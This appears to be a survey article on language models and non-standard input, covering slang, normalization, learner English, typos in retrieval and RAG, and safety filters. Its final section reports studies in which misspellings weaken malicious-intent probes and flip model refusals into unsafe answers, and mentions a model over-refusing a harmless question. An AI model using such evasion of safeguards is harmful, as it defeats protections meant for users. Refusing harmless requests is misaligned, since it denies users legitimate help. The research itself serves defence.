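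In *SlangDIT* (2025), a benchmark for translating slang, larger models were better than smaller ones at spotting slang in a sentence, and reasoning models were better than ordinary models of the same size. Qwen2.5-14B had an F1 score of 51 out of 100, where F1 penalises both missed terms and false alarms. A fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters reached 78, and a model trained to reason about a term's possible senses reached 86. Much of Qwen2.5-14B's shortfall therefore came from a lack of training on the task.

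Machine-written slang may be a poor substitute for human-written slang in such tests. *Far Out* (2026) tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on Australian and Indian slang, using both sentences from the web and generated ones. The larger models' scores differed by up to 10 points between the two sources. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) trained Llama models on slang entries written either by people or by GPT-4o. Neither set helped much on two of the three tasks, and the human entries were more useful on the third.

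### Lexical normalization, with one post worked through

Lexical normalization rewrites informal text in standard form, word by word. It can split one word into two or join two into one, but it doesn't reorder or rephrase the sentence. Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MultiLexNorm++*, give this Indonesian Instagram comment, which means "Congratulations, I hope I can catch up soon":

| Original | selamatselamat | smg | ku | cpt | nyusul |
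|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | selamatselamat | semoga | ku | cepat | menyusul |

Two of the three changes restore missing vowels, and the third restores a prefix that people drop in speech. The annotators did not change "selamatselamat", although the standard spelling is "selamat-selamat".

Buaphet and colleagues built a system that would handle such a comment in three steps:

1. A small model marks the words that need changing, here "smg", "cpt" and "nyusul".
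2. A lookup table replaces a marked word if annotators nearly always replaced it with the same standard word in the training data. "Smg" would probably become "semoga" at this point.
3. A large language model handles what remains. It receives the comment with the word marked, plus eight solved examples.

The usual measure is the error reduction rate. It subtracts the number of wrong replacements from the number of correct ones and divides the result by the number of words that needed replacing. If a system fixed "smg" and "cpt", missed "nyusul" and changed "ku" to the fuller form "aku", it would score (2 − 1) / 3, or 33%. The score is negative when wrong replacements outnumber correct ones. Bucur, Cosma and Dinu (2021) point out in *Sequence-to-Sequence Lexical Normalization with Multilingual Transformers* that the measure can be unfair, because a sensible replacement counts as an error if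 the annotators left the word alone.

### The MultiLexNorm benchmark and language models

In 2021, MultiLexNorm combined annotated posts in 12 languages and language mixtures. *ÚFAL at MultiLexNorm 2021* (Samuel and Straka, 2021) describes the winning system, ÚFAL, a version of the byte-level model ByT5 fine-tuned to rewrite one marked word at a time. Buaphet and colleagues added five Asian languages and compared ÚFAL with their own three-step system. The table gives error reduction rates for selected languages. The lookup table in the third column replaces every word with its most frequent replacement in the training data and uses no language model.

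| Language | Words needing change | Lookup table only | ÚFAL | Three steps, Llama 3.3 70B | Three steps, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 64.9 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 69.4 |
| Dutch | 28% | 37.6 | 57.0 | 42.7 | 56.4 |
| Turkish | 37% | 15.4 | 57.6 | 40.3 | 54.9 |
| Indonesian | 47% | 58.9 | 67.9 | 63.2 | 68.4 |
| Vietnamese | 16% | 75.6 | 77.4 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Thai | 5% | 41.9 | 6.9 | 40.4 | 44.0 |
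| Japanese | 7% | 5.8 | 39.2 | 16.3 | 22.5 |
| Korean | 8% | 6.4 | −2.4 | −14.8 | −8.7 |
| All 17 datasets | 16% | 38.3 | 53.6 | 46.2 | 53.5 |

In English, the lookup table alone scores within six points of the best system, so most of the spellings that can be fixed are familiar forms like "u". The table fails in Turkish, presumably because Turkish words take so many endings that few informal spellings recur exactly.

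Size and general knowledge gave the language models no overall advantage. GPT-4o matched ÚFAL, a much smaller and older system, only with the help of the lookup table. Without the extra components, GPT-4o averaged 49.1 and Llama 32.4, which is worse than the lookup table alone. The most common error was choosing the wrong standard word, followed by changing words that needed no change. GPT-4o is old by late 2026, and newer models may well do better.

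ÚFAL probably failed in Thai and Korean because it works in bytes. A Thai or Korean word takes nearly ten bytes on average, compared with fewer than five for an English word. When Buaphet and colleagues converted the Thai posts to Latin letters, ÚFAL's score rose from 6.9 to 35.4. They report that conversion helped in all three non-Latin scripts, but in their results the Japanese score fell slightly, from 39.2 to 38.3.

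Training one model on many languages also has limits. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) trained a small character-level model of fixed size on one to twelve of the benchmark's languages. Accuracy in each language peaked when the model was trained on a few languages, then declined steadily as more were added.

### What normalization gains and what it erases

Normalization is meant to help programs built for edited text. Buaphet and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it improved name recognition, grammatical parsing, sentiment analysis and translation. The original competition used parsing as a second test because a parser trained on newspapers handles words like "smg" poorly.

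That case is weaker for large language models, which were trained on a lot of informal text. In the translation tests by Peters and Martins described earlier, automatically correcting Reddit comments made every model's translations worse.

The argument against converting text to standard form is that doing so often changes its meaning or tone, as the benchmark's own data show. One Japanese tweet calls something "omoroi", a word for "funny" associated with the Osaka region. The annotated standard version is "omoshiroi desu", which replaces the regional word with the standard one and adds the polite ending "desu". The factual content stays the same, but the remark is no longer casual or regional. The Vietnamese example likewise changes "zui" and "dô", which seem to imitate a southern pronunciation, to "vui" and "vô". Removing the extra letters from a stretched "more" would lose the enthusiasm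 that GPT-4 preserved in its German translation.

Hiding these signals could help some writers, though. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that models adjust their style to questions in African American English and give explanations at a lower reading level. Dialect can also cause toxicity filters to wrongly flag text. Normalization might prevent this, but fixing the model would be better because normalization erases the writer's dialect.

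Normalizing non-standard text suits some uses but not others. A parser or a search index can work from a normalized copy, but a model that has to reply to the writer, judge their mood or keep their voice in translation should get the original.

### Errors that learners make

Learner errors follow patterns. In *BLiSS 1.0*, Gao, Salhan and colleagues (2025) started with about 2.8 million pairs of learner sentences and corrections, mostly from an online English school, and kept 136,867 that met strict criteria. The five most common error types made up two thirds of the pairs they kept.

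| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing article or similar word | 19.0% | She bought car |
| Singular for plural, or the reverse | 15.5% | He has three brother |
| Wrong preposition | 13.7% | It depends of the price |
| Unneeded article or similar word | 11.5% | when we play the sports |
| Wrong tense | 7.7% | Yesterday I go to work |

These shares cover only grammatical errors, because Gao and colleagues removed spelling and punctuation errors. They also discarded over 95% of the candidate sentences, so the true proportions may differ.

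Learners' errors often come from their first language. Spanish speakers may write "actually" when they mean "currently", because Spanish "actualmente" means "currently", and French speakers may write "confortable" for "comfortable", as in French. Of these two errors, only the misspelling is likely to make the tokenizer split a word into smaller pieces. A missing "the" leaves the other words intact, so if grammar errors confuse a model, the cause must usually be something else.

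Most of these errors don't change the meaning, but a wrong or missing preposition can. "The price fell by 20 dollars" and "the price fell to 20 dollars" lead to different answers, and "the price fell 20 dollars" suggests the first even if the writer meant the second.

### Learner English and typos together

Learners also make typos, so in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the performance models lose when learner English and typos occur together with the sum of the losses from each alone. They used a program called Trans-EnV to rewrite test questions as beginners with eight different first languages might write them, and MulTypo to put typos in 10%, 40% or 70% of the words.

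The next table shows results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with typos in 70% of words. The averages over the eight first languages are calculated from the scores Liu and colleagues report for each language.

| Model | Clean score | Lost to learner English | Lost to typos | Sum | Lost to both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 21.0 |
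| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 12.8 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2 | 20.6 | 19.1 | 39.7 | 27.0 |

For three of the four models, the combined loss is within two points of the sum of the separate losses. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.2's combined loss is about 10.8 points smaller than the sum on average, but the scores they publish for it imply a difference close to zero.

Llama is the exception, and its clean score looks suspicious. Typos in 10% of words apparently lowered its score by 10.5 points in standard English but by less than one point in learner English, and its clean score is identical to Qwen's. If the true clean score were around 60, Llama would be much less of an exception.

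On the other two closed tests, the loss from learner English and typos together was also close to the sum of their separate losses. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, learner English lowered scores by 19 to 22 points, and typos in 70% of words lowered them by 5 to 19, depending on the model. The average difference between the combined loss and the sum was 0.1 points, although individual results varied widely. On HellaSwag, learner English lowered scores by 10 to 12 points and typos by about 3, and the combined loss was slightly below the sum.

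The results on open-ended tasks are mixed. In the following table, a positive figure means that the two changes together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. MT-Bench figures are in points awarded by a judge model, and the clean scores were between 3.5 and 4.4. The other figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Conversation (MT-Bench) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Preferred answers (AlpacaFarm) |
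|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +0.21 | −8.4 | +5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.15 | +6.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.12 | −9.8 | +2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.03 | −0.4 | +1.1 |

AlpacaFarm is the only dataset where the effect has the same direction for every model, and most of its effects are small. Chance may explain some of the other results. The models sampled their answers at random, and the calculations for all eight first languages use the same clean and typo-only scores. An unusually high or low clean score would therefore shift all eight results in the same direction and make the effect look consistent.

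On closed questions, the best estimate is that the combined loss roughly equals the sum of the two separate losses. Liu and colleagues describe it as typically smaller than the sum, but that conclusion depends heavily on the Llama and GPT-5.2 figures for MMLU. The data don't support a general rule for open-ended tasks.

### Whether generated learner English is realistic

The larger problem is the learner English itself. GPT-5.2 loses 15 points on MMLU, far more than typos cause at any error rate, but there are good reasons to doubt that real learners face a loss that large.

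The program in *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first replaces difficult words with simpler ones. It then goes through a list of errors associated with the chosen first language, such as omitting a preposition. For each error, a language model checks whether it could occur in the sentence and, if so, inserts it. A second model rejects any change that alters the meaning.

This second model is instructed to ignore missing or incorrect prepositions, so it could accept a change from "The price fell to 20 dollars" to "the price fell 20 dollars". In one published example, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" becomes "Joe has twice many car Robert". When people reviewed 200 changes that the checker had accepted, they found that about 16% altered the meaning. If a question goes through three changes that each carry that risk, there is about a 42% chance that at least one alters the meaning.

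Judging by the models' scores, many questions do seem to have become unanswerable. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on GSM8K, where the models scored between 91.1 and 96.4 on the clean questions. On the beginner versions, all seven averaged between 71.9 and 76.7, including models that reason at length. If the problems were merely harder to read, the stronger models should have understood more of them. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues tested models with typos, the strongest lost about a third as much as the weaker ones.

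WinoGrande offers two possible words for a gap in a sentence, so random guessing would score 50. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 83.7 to 37.4 on the intermediate learner versions, the 46.3-point drop that Lee and colleagues highlight. It may have scored below chance because the prompt also allowed "none of the above", which models could reasonably choose if neither word seemed to fit.

The number of inserted errors also differs by first language, which makes comparisons between languages unreliable. The table lists the average number of changes per GSM8K problem in Lee and colleagues' beginner versions alongside the losses Liu and colleagues found when 70% of words had typos.

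| First language | Changes per problem | Points lost, with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.5 | 36–37 |
| Russian | 3.5 | 34 |
| Portuguese | 3.3 | 36 |
| Japanese | 3.2 | 30–32 |
| Arabic | 3.1 | 36–37 |
| German | 2.2 | 30–32 |
| Mandarin | 2.0 | 30–32 |
| French | 1.2 | 24 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that models do worse when the writer's first language is distant from English or scarce in training data. Neither factor explains why models do as badly on English written by Spanish speakers as on English written by Arabic speakers. The number of changes explains most of the ranking of first languages, with Japanese as the main exception.

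The same applies to the 18 regional dialects, which lowered GSM8K scores by much less, between 1.4 and 2.5 points. Newfoundland English averaged 4.3 changes per problem and had some of the lowest scores. The English of south-east England averaged 0.2 changes and had almost no effect.

Native speakers also found fault with the program's dialects. For *DialectLLM* (2026), three speakers of each of six dialects compared its conversations with Trans-EnV's and preferred DialectLLM's about 99% of the time. They described many of Trans-EnV's grammatical changes as awkward or wrong. But speakers also found some of DialectLLM's user messages exaggerated, with too many words such as "youse" and "like", which tends to happen when a dialect is written by adding its best-known features.

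The position of an error matters as well as its type. Gao and colleagues took real learner sentences such as "There are a lot of benefits when we play the sports", moved the error elsewhere, as in "when the we play sports", and measured which version a model assigned a higher probability. Three bilingual language models assigned the original a higher probability in 61% to 68% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The French–English model did so in 82% of cases when the writer was a French speaker. Models evidently assign lower probability to errors in implausible places, so a program that inserts errors there will probably overstate the harm that real learner errors cause.

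Grammar errors written by hand seem to do much less damage. TokSuite's altered questions, written by native speakers, include errors in articles, prepositions, tenses and agreement. Altıntaş and colleagues report no loss for their byte-level model on the English grammar errors, although the questions were very easy. Lacalamita (2026), in a thesis on film recommendations and privacy bias, also found that grammatical rewrites barely changed the output of three models, unlike typos and dialect.

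Better learner text already exists. The online school's collection alone contains about 1.18 million essays by roughly 174,000 students, and *StudentSim* (2026) uses it to train models that imitate individual learners. The errors in this collection are real, although the texts are essays rather than questions to a chatbot.

### Prompts from native and non-native writers

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used real requests for help with writing that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese. A model translated them into English at set levels of skill, from 1 to 4, in content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capitals). This produced 190,911 versions, and 34 open models answered a sample of 5,000.

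The models didn't copy spelling and grammar errors into their answers, but they did mirror poor organization and limited vocabulary, which is unfortunate for someone who wants help sounding more fluent. Answer quality also fell by between 0.04 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each step down in one skill, while a tenfold increase in model size raised it by about 0.21.

Part of this loss is unrelated to noise. At the lowest content level, the translator had to make the ideas vague, off-topic or insufficient. The judge model scored each answer against a full translation of the original request, so a model lost marks for missing details it had never received. Mechanics is closer to noise, and it had one of the two largest effects on quality. This does not fit well with Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that surface mistakes matter less than higher-level qualities. The effects they found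 are also small enough for the judge's reliability to matter, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.55).

There is less evidence from real writers. In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) collected more than 12,000 annotations from 124 people with different first languages. They found that models performed differently on prompts from native and non-native speakers, and also on prompts from native speakers from Western countries compared with those from everyone else.

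Reusens and colleagues also found that answers to non-native speakers got worse when the model detected, or was told, that the writer wasn't a native speaker. Some of the disadvantage therefore comes from the model's assumptions about the writer, and correcting a prompt's grammar won't remove that part if the model can still identify the writer as non-native.

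## Misspelled queries in search and retrieval-augmented generation

In most of the tests so far, the model received everything it needed along with the misspelled question. A RAG system first has to find the right documents, and a typo can make it retrieve the wrong ones before the language model receives anything.

### Keyword matching and dense retrieval

Keyword search compares words exactly. BM25, the standard method, has three steps:

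1. It lists every word in the collection together with the documents that contain it.
2. For each word in the query, it looks up those documents and raises their scores. Rare words count for more than common ones.
3. It returns the documents with the highest totals.

A Bing user searched for "sydeny climate". If no document contains the same typo, BM25 ranks documents by "climate" alone.

A dense retriever compares vectors instead:

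1. An encoder, usually a language model, turns each document into a vector, which the system stores.
2. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too.
3. The system returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's.

Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) found in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking* that this method does not cope well with misspelled words, even though it can match "climate" with a page that only mentions "weather".

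Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) explained why in a second paper, *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*. BERT's tokenizer has one token for "information" but splits "infromation" into four. They found that a single typo changed two or three tokens in about three quarters of their queries, which averaged only seven tokens. The more tokens a typo changed, the further it moved the query's vector.

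Suppose a query's vector is 10 degrees from the right document's vector and 40 degrees from a wrong document's vector on the other side. If a typo turns the query vector 25 degrees towards the wrong document, the angles become 35 and 15 degrees, and the wrong document ranks first.

### What one typo cost early retrievers

For their first test, Zhuang and Zuccon used MS MARCO, which contains 8.8 million passages and real Bing queries of about six words. They put one synthetic typo into each of 6,980 queries. A query scores 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth place, or 0 if the passage is not in the top ten. The table shows the average scores. A re-ranker is a slower model that reads the query and a passage together and reorders the dense retriever's results.

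| Method | Clean | One typo | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.120 | 36% |
| Dense retriever | 0.296 | 0.141 | 52% |
| Dense retriever, trained on typos | 0.300 | 0.219 | 27% |
| Re-ranker | 0.379 | 0.250 | 34% |
| Re-ranker, trained on typos | 0.374 | 0.289 | 23% |

One typo removed most of the dense retriever's advantage over keyword search. About 300 queries got better results with the typo, generally because it was in an unimportant word. In the 2022 test, which put no typos in common words like "the", BM25 lost 49% and a similar dense retriever lost 58%.

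Zhuang and Zuccon's test with natural typos doesn't support their conclusion that dense retrievers are more sensitive to typos than BM25. They took 60 misspelled queries typed by AOL users from a public collection that already included human corrections, and added judgements of which passages were relevant. On these queries, nDCG@10 fell by 60% for BM25 and 61% for the dense retriever. This measure scores the first ten results, giving more credit for relevant passages nearer the top.

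They also call the tokenizer the root cause of the problem, so they tried CharacterBERT, a version of BERT that builds one vector for each word from its letters, which means a typo can't split the word. Without special training, its score still fell from 0.327 to 0.159 with typos in the queries, while ordinary BERT's fell from 0.325 to 0.136. Preventing the splits reduced the loss by only about a tenth, which again suggests that most of the loss comes from the wrong letters themselves.

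### Training retrievers on typos

The simplest remedy, which Zhuang and Zuccon call typo-aware training, is to insert a typo into each training query with 50% probability, so that the retriever is also trained to find the right passage from misspelled queries.

Their second method, self-teaching, uses the model's own ranking for the clean query as a lesson:

1. It copies a training query and puts a typo in the copy.
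2. The model scores the same passages for both versions and converts each set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Training pushes the probabilities for the misspelled version towards those for the clean one, which it holds fixed.

The quantity that training minimises is

L = −log s(p⁺ | q) + Σ s(p | q′) log [ s(p | q′) / s(p | q) ]

q is the clean query, q′ the misspelled copy, p⁺ the right passage and s(p | q) the probability of passage p given the query. The first term trains the model to find the right passage from the clean query. The second, summed over all the passages, is zero when both queries give each passage the same probability. If three passages get 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the clean query but 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the misspelled one, the second term is 0.34. For the misspelled query, the model therefore learns from the probabilities of all the passages, not only from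 which passage is right.

Others built on these methods. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022), in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, pulled the vector of each misspelled query towards that of its clean version. Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, made 40 misspelled copies of each query and also matched the scores in reverse, from each passage to the queries that might fit it. This dual self-teaching is meant to keep a misspelled query away from unrelated queries. Tasawong and colleagues retrained all the methods in the same way and tested them on MS MARCO.

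| Training | BERT, clean | BERT, one typo | CharacterBERT, clean | CharacterBERT, one typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean queries only | 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.321 | 0.162 |
| Typos added | 0.334 | 0.227 | 0.326 | 0.258 |
| Typos added, vectors pulled together | 0.335 | 0.234 | 0.330 | 0.263 |
| Self-teaching | 0.333 | 0.237 | 0.332 | 0.274 |
| Dual self-teaching | 0.336 | 0.260 | 0.332 | 0.288 |

Simply adding typos brings most of the improvement, and the more elaborate methods add less. None of the methods lowers the score on clean queries, but a single typo still lowers the best combination's score by 13%.

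The same program made the typos for training and testing, which inflates every method's scores. But the benefit carried over to the AOL queries, where dual self-teaching raised CharacterBERT's score on misspelled queries from 0.268 to 0.529, compared with 0.673 for the corrected versions. Zhuang and Zuccon had chosen these queries to contain equal numbers of four simple slips, all of which the program also makes, so the results give little evidence about guesses like "garbledygook". Researchers have had few other sets of real typos to test on, and *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024) still used the same 60 queries.

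### Embedding models of 2025 and 2026

Many current retrievers use encoders built from large language models. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) used Zhuang and Zuccon's typo program to test several of these retrievers, again with one typo per query. The table shows nDCG@10 on MS MARCO, out of 100, with approximate drops.

| Retriever | Parameters | Clean score | Relative drop |
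|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (2022) | 110 million | 40.7 | 42% |
| BGE-M3 (2024) | 561 million | 38.4 | 17% |
| Qwen3, Linq and GTE (2024–2025) | 7–8 billion | 43.7–46.0 | 6–12% |
| DIVER and ReasonEmbed (2025) | 4 and 8 billion | 31.4 and 32.3 | 27% |

The general-purpose models in the third row are much more robust than the early dense retrievers. They are probably more robust than keyword search too, since BM25 lost 36% to 49% on the same kind of typo. That figure comes from a separate test with a different measure, as Li and colleagues left BM25 out of theirs.

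They suggest that training on large amounts of messy web text may explain the improvement, but the last row shows that such training isn't enough. ReasonEmbed and the Qwen3 retriever have the same number of parameters and the same underlying language model. ReasonEmbed's developers then trained it for questions that require reasoning, and a typo lowers its score at least twice as much. The benchmark for such questions has queries of around 100 words or more, so this training may have made the model worse at short queries in general. Its score on queries without typos is also much lower.

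One typo does less harm in a longer query. Contriever lost 42% on MS MARCO but only 24% on Natural Questions, where queries average nine words instead of six. Questions to chatbots are usually even longer, but that also gives the writer more chances to make a mistake.

Larger models also did better in two narrower studies. In *TeleEmbedBench* (2026), a test on telecommunications documents, incomplete and noisy queries lowered the Qwen3 retriever's accuracy from 0.640 to 0.601, and most smaller models lost a similar or larger share of their accuracy. *When Claims Evolve* (2025), which matched altered claims with fact-checks, found retrievers based on Mistral-7B more robust than older ones. Some of the older models did worse when only the capitals changed, because their tokenizers treat "apple" and "Apple" as different tokens.

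### From a bad search to a bad answer

A RAG system usually gives the language model only a few passages, so one that slips from second place to twentieth is usually left out. A re-ranker can sometimes bring it back, but only if the first search found it. In Zhuang and Zuccon's 2022 test, the ordinary dense retriever ranked the right passage in its top thousand for 95% of clean queries but only 69% of misspelled ones. Typo-aware training moved the right passage for "sydeny climate" from outside the top thousand to rank 127, which is still too low for a system that uses only five passages.

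In *QE-RAG*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how misspelled questions affect the final answer. They misspelled 20% or 40% of the questions in six datasets, using simulated key slips, look-alike letters and common misspellings. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B then answered from three retrieved passages. The average score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, fell from 41.8 to 38.0 with 20% of questions misspelled and to 34.4 with 40%.

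These drops are modest because most of the questions had no misspellings. If scores on those questions did not change, scores on the misspelled ones fell by about 19 points on average, or 45%.

The team also tested the models on clean and misspelled questions, pairing each with passages retrieved using either version. Correcting only the question or only the search query improved answers compared with leaving both misspelled, and correcting both worked best. Typos therefore harm both the search and the model's reading of the question.

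The answering model can often make up for the second kind of harm. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions with typos in 10% or 25% of the words. Without any documents, the models did much worse on the misspelled questions. When given only the correct documents, they mostly recovered, especially at 10%, probably because the right document usually contains the correct spelling of the misspelled word. A model given the wrong documents doesn't have this help and must rely on what it learned in training.

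In the complete system, answer quality mostly followed search quality. Perçin and colleagues found that changes in the system's answer scores correlated more with changes in search scores than with changes in the model's scores when it was given the correct documents, though the correlations with search were still weak. With 25% typos on Natural Questions, the correlation was 0.40 for the search and 0.03 for the model. They also found BM25 more robust to typos than two dense retrievers, Contriever and a small BGE model, but neither is of the newer kind.

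Some systems let the model decide whether to search, and misspellings can cause errors in that decision too. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems on questions that require combining several facts. Spelling errors lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ-32B from 63.4% to 50.6%. Models skipped a search they needed in up to 9.4% of misspelled cases, apparently because they were overconfident in their own interpretation. The noise was heavy, however, with five of twelve words wrong in the published example, including "ar" for "of".

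### Errors in the stored documents

A misspelled query harms only one search, and the user can notice the mistake and try again, whereas an error in a stored document affects everyone who needs that document until someone corrects the text and updates the index.

A single error usually matters less in a document than in a query because documents are longer. In MS MARCO, one typo affects about 17% of the words in an average query but 2% of those in an average passage. The scanning errors in OHRBench did serious harm because they damaged much more of the text, including whole tables and charts.

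*SAGE* (2025) tests the effect of noise in documents by making 18 altered versions of each one, keeping the queries clean and comparing the search scores. But it averages the results for character noise with those for inserted and deleted passages, so we can't tell from that average how much misspellings alone matter.

### Correcting the query before the search

Search engines usually correct a query's spelling before searching. Zhuang and Zuccon compared this approach with their robust retriever, CharacterBERT with self-teaching. The spell-checkers were pyspellchecker, a free rule-based program, and Microsoft's commercial checker for Bing, which also learns from how people search. The first two columns use the same score as Zhuang and Zuccon's earlier test, and the third uses nDCG@10.

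| Method | MS MARCO, clean | MS MARCO, one typo | AOL, real typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no correction | 0.325 | 0.136 | 0.283 |
| BERT with pyspellchecker | 0.276 | 0.231 | 0.475 |
| BERT with Bing's checker | 0.324 | 0.303 | 0.716 |
| Robust retriever, no correction | 0.325 | 0.263 | 0.473 |

Bing's checker was clearly the best, and on the AOL queries it brought the score almost up to the one for human corrections (0.722). The free checker harmed clean queries because it "corrected" words that were already right. By these figures, it would improve results overall only if more than about a third of queries contained a typo, while the usual estimate for web search is 10% to 15%. The robust retriever did not harm clean queries on MS MARCO.

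Language models are not necessarily better at correcting queries. In QE-RAG, Zhang and colleagues had the answering model correct each question before the search. They compared this with a retriever trained on typos and with a corrector they had trained to consult retrieved passages before changing the question.

| Method | No questions misspelled | 20% misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.8 | 38.0 |
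| Model told to correct the question | 27.9 | 26.9 |
| Retriever trained on typos | 42.3 | 39.1 |
| Trained corrector with retrieved passages | 42.3 | 40.2 |

Direct correction lowered the score by a third even when the question contained no errors. Asking the model only to consider whether the question contained errors made no difference. The trained corrector did not lower the score on clean questions and recovered about two fifths of the loss on misspelled ones.

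With Llama, direct correction lowered the score by 46% on TriviaQA but by only 8% on PopQA, which was designed to include obscure subjects. These results don't fit well with Zhang and colleagues' plausible explanation that models replace unusual wording with something more common and may not recognise rare facts. TriviaQA's questions are nearly twice as long as PopQA's, and the models may have been rewriting or answering them instead of correcting them. Newer models would probably follow the instruction better.

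Any spelling corrector still risks changing rare words that are correct. Perçin and colleagues note that spell-checkers often flag "agentic", a recent term in AI. A checker that first looked for the word in the stored documents would leave it unchanged if it appeared there. Searching with both the original and the corrected query would also protect unusual names, but it would require a second search.

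Product codes are harder to handle, and none of these studies tested them. A code with one wrong digit may be the code of another product, and keyword search would return that product as an exact match. A system should leave codes unchanged and, if it finds no exact match, show the user similar codes to choose from.

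## Safety filters, moderation and medical advice under misspelled input

To protect chatbots from misuse, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests and often add a filter, a smaller program that flags suspicious messages before the model answers. The model and the filter both learn from examples. If most of those examples use standard spelling, a typo can weaken the protection even though the model still understands the request.

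### A filter that misses what the model understands

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured this mismatch. Their filter, a probe, takes a vector from inside Llama-3.1-8B while that model processes a message, and uses it to classify whether the writer's intent is malicious, as in a scam or an attempt to override the model's instructions. They trained the probe on clean messages from 29 public datasets, then tested it on messages with an average of 3.3 synthetic errors in spelling, capitals and punctuation. A judge model found that the errors they studied left the intent unchanged in 94.6% of pairs of clean and altered messages.

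| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Malicious messages caught, clean | Malicious messages caught, with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| 5% | 99.5% | 96.7% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the errors raised the number of malicious messages the probe missed from 26 to 146 per 1,000. A looser setting catches most of the additional missed messages, but the probe then flags five times as many harmless ones. David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of real messages to language models contain typing or grammar errors, so a filter has to handle them routinely.

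In three models, a typo rotated the affected token's vector by 43 to 56 degrees on average. These typos didn't change the number of tokens, so the rotation wasn't caused by words splitting into more tokens. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the effect remained, but it can still cause errors in a probe that relies on a single vector close to a typo.

The best remedy uses this quick recovery by adding a short fixed text after the user's message and taking the vector from that text.

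| Version of the probe | Points lost to errors |
|---|---|
| Original | 12.0 |
| Trained on messages with errors | 3.7 |
| Average of the last 16 vectors | 0.9 |
| Vector taken after the added text | 0.6 |

Averaging helped less in a harsher test with typos throughout the message, where the original probe lost 6.9 points and the 16-vector average lost 4.5. Another design, which averaged over the whole message, lost only 0.3 points in the first test but 16.8 in this one. A developer who tests defences against only one pattern of errors could easily choose the wrong defence.

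Unfamiliar datasets were a bigger weakness for the probe than typos. When David and colleagues tested five probe designs on datasets they had left out of training, accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%, even before they added any errors.

### Refusals that change in both directions

Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, tested several open models' own safety training by giving them harmful requests altered with realistic typos and paraphrases. The changes turned some refusals into unsafe answers and some unsafe answers into refusals. They conclude that current safety training is fragile and depends on context.

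Like overall accuracy, an overall refusal rate can understate how many responses change, because newly refused requests offset newly answered ones. Some responses also change by chance when requests are unaltered, so only changes beyond that baseline count as an effect of the typos.

Changing from an answer to a refusal is an improvement only if the request was harmful. Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless questions because a word has a second, dangerous meaning. Llama 2, for example, treated a question about coke, the soft drink, as if it were about the drug. A typo that produces such a word might cause the same mistake. Zinjad and colleagues could not test for this because they used harmful requests.

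### Toxicity filters and harmless dialect

Toxicity filters, which score comments for insults and threats, already had the same weakness in the late 2010s. Filters such as Google's Perspective gave some insults much lower scores when they were misspelled. Many newer moderation tools are language models and should recognise more misspellings, but the probe's losses show that a filter can fail on a message even when its underlying model interprets it correctly.

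Filters can also make the opposite error and flag harmless text. Early filters learned from tweets that people had labelled as offensive or inoffensive, and they flagged African American English more often than other English. The labels were part of the cause, because people who don't know a dialect can mistake friendly or neutral remarks for abuse, and a filter trained on their labels repeats the mistake.

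Reducing missed abuse can increase false alarms, and vice versa. If developers add misspelled insults to the training data but leave the harmless examples in standard spelling, the filter can learn to treat non-standard spelling as a sign of abuse. The harmless examples therefore need typos too, along with remarks by real dialect speakers that other speakers of the dialect have judged harmless. A useful test would report missed abuse and false alarms separately for standard text, text with typos and each dialect, rather than a single accuracy figure.

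### Spelling, tone and medical advice

People often write about their health when they are tired, ill or in a hurry. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain typos.

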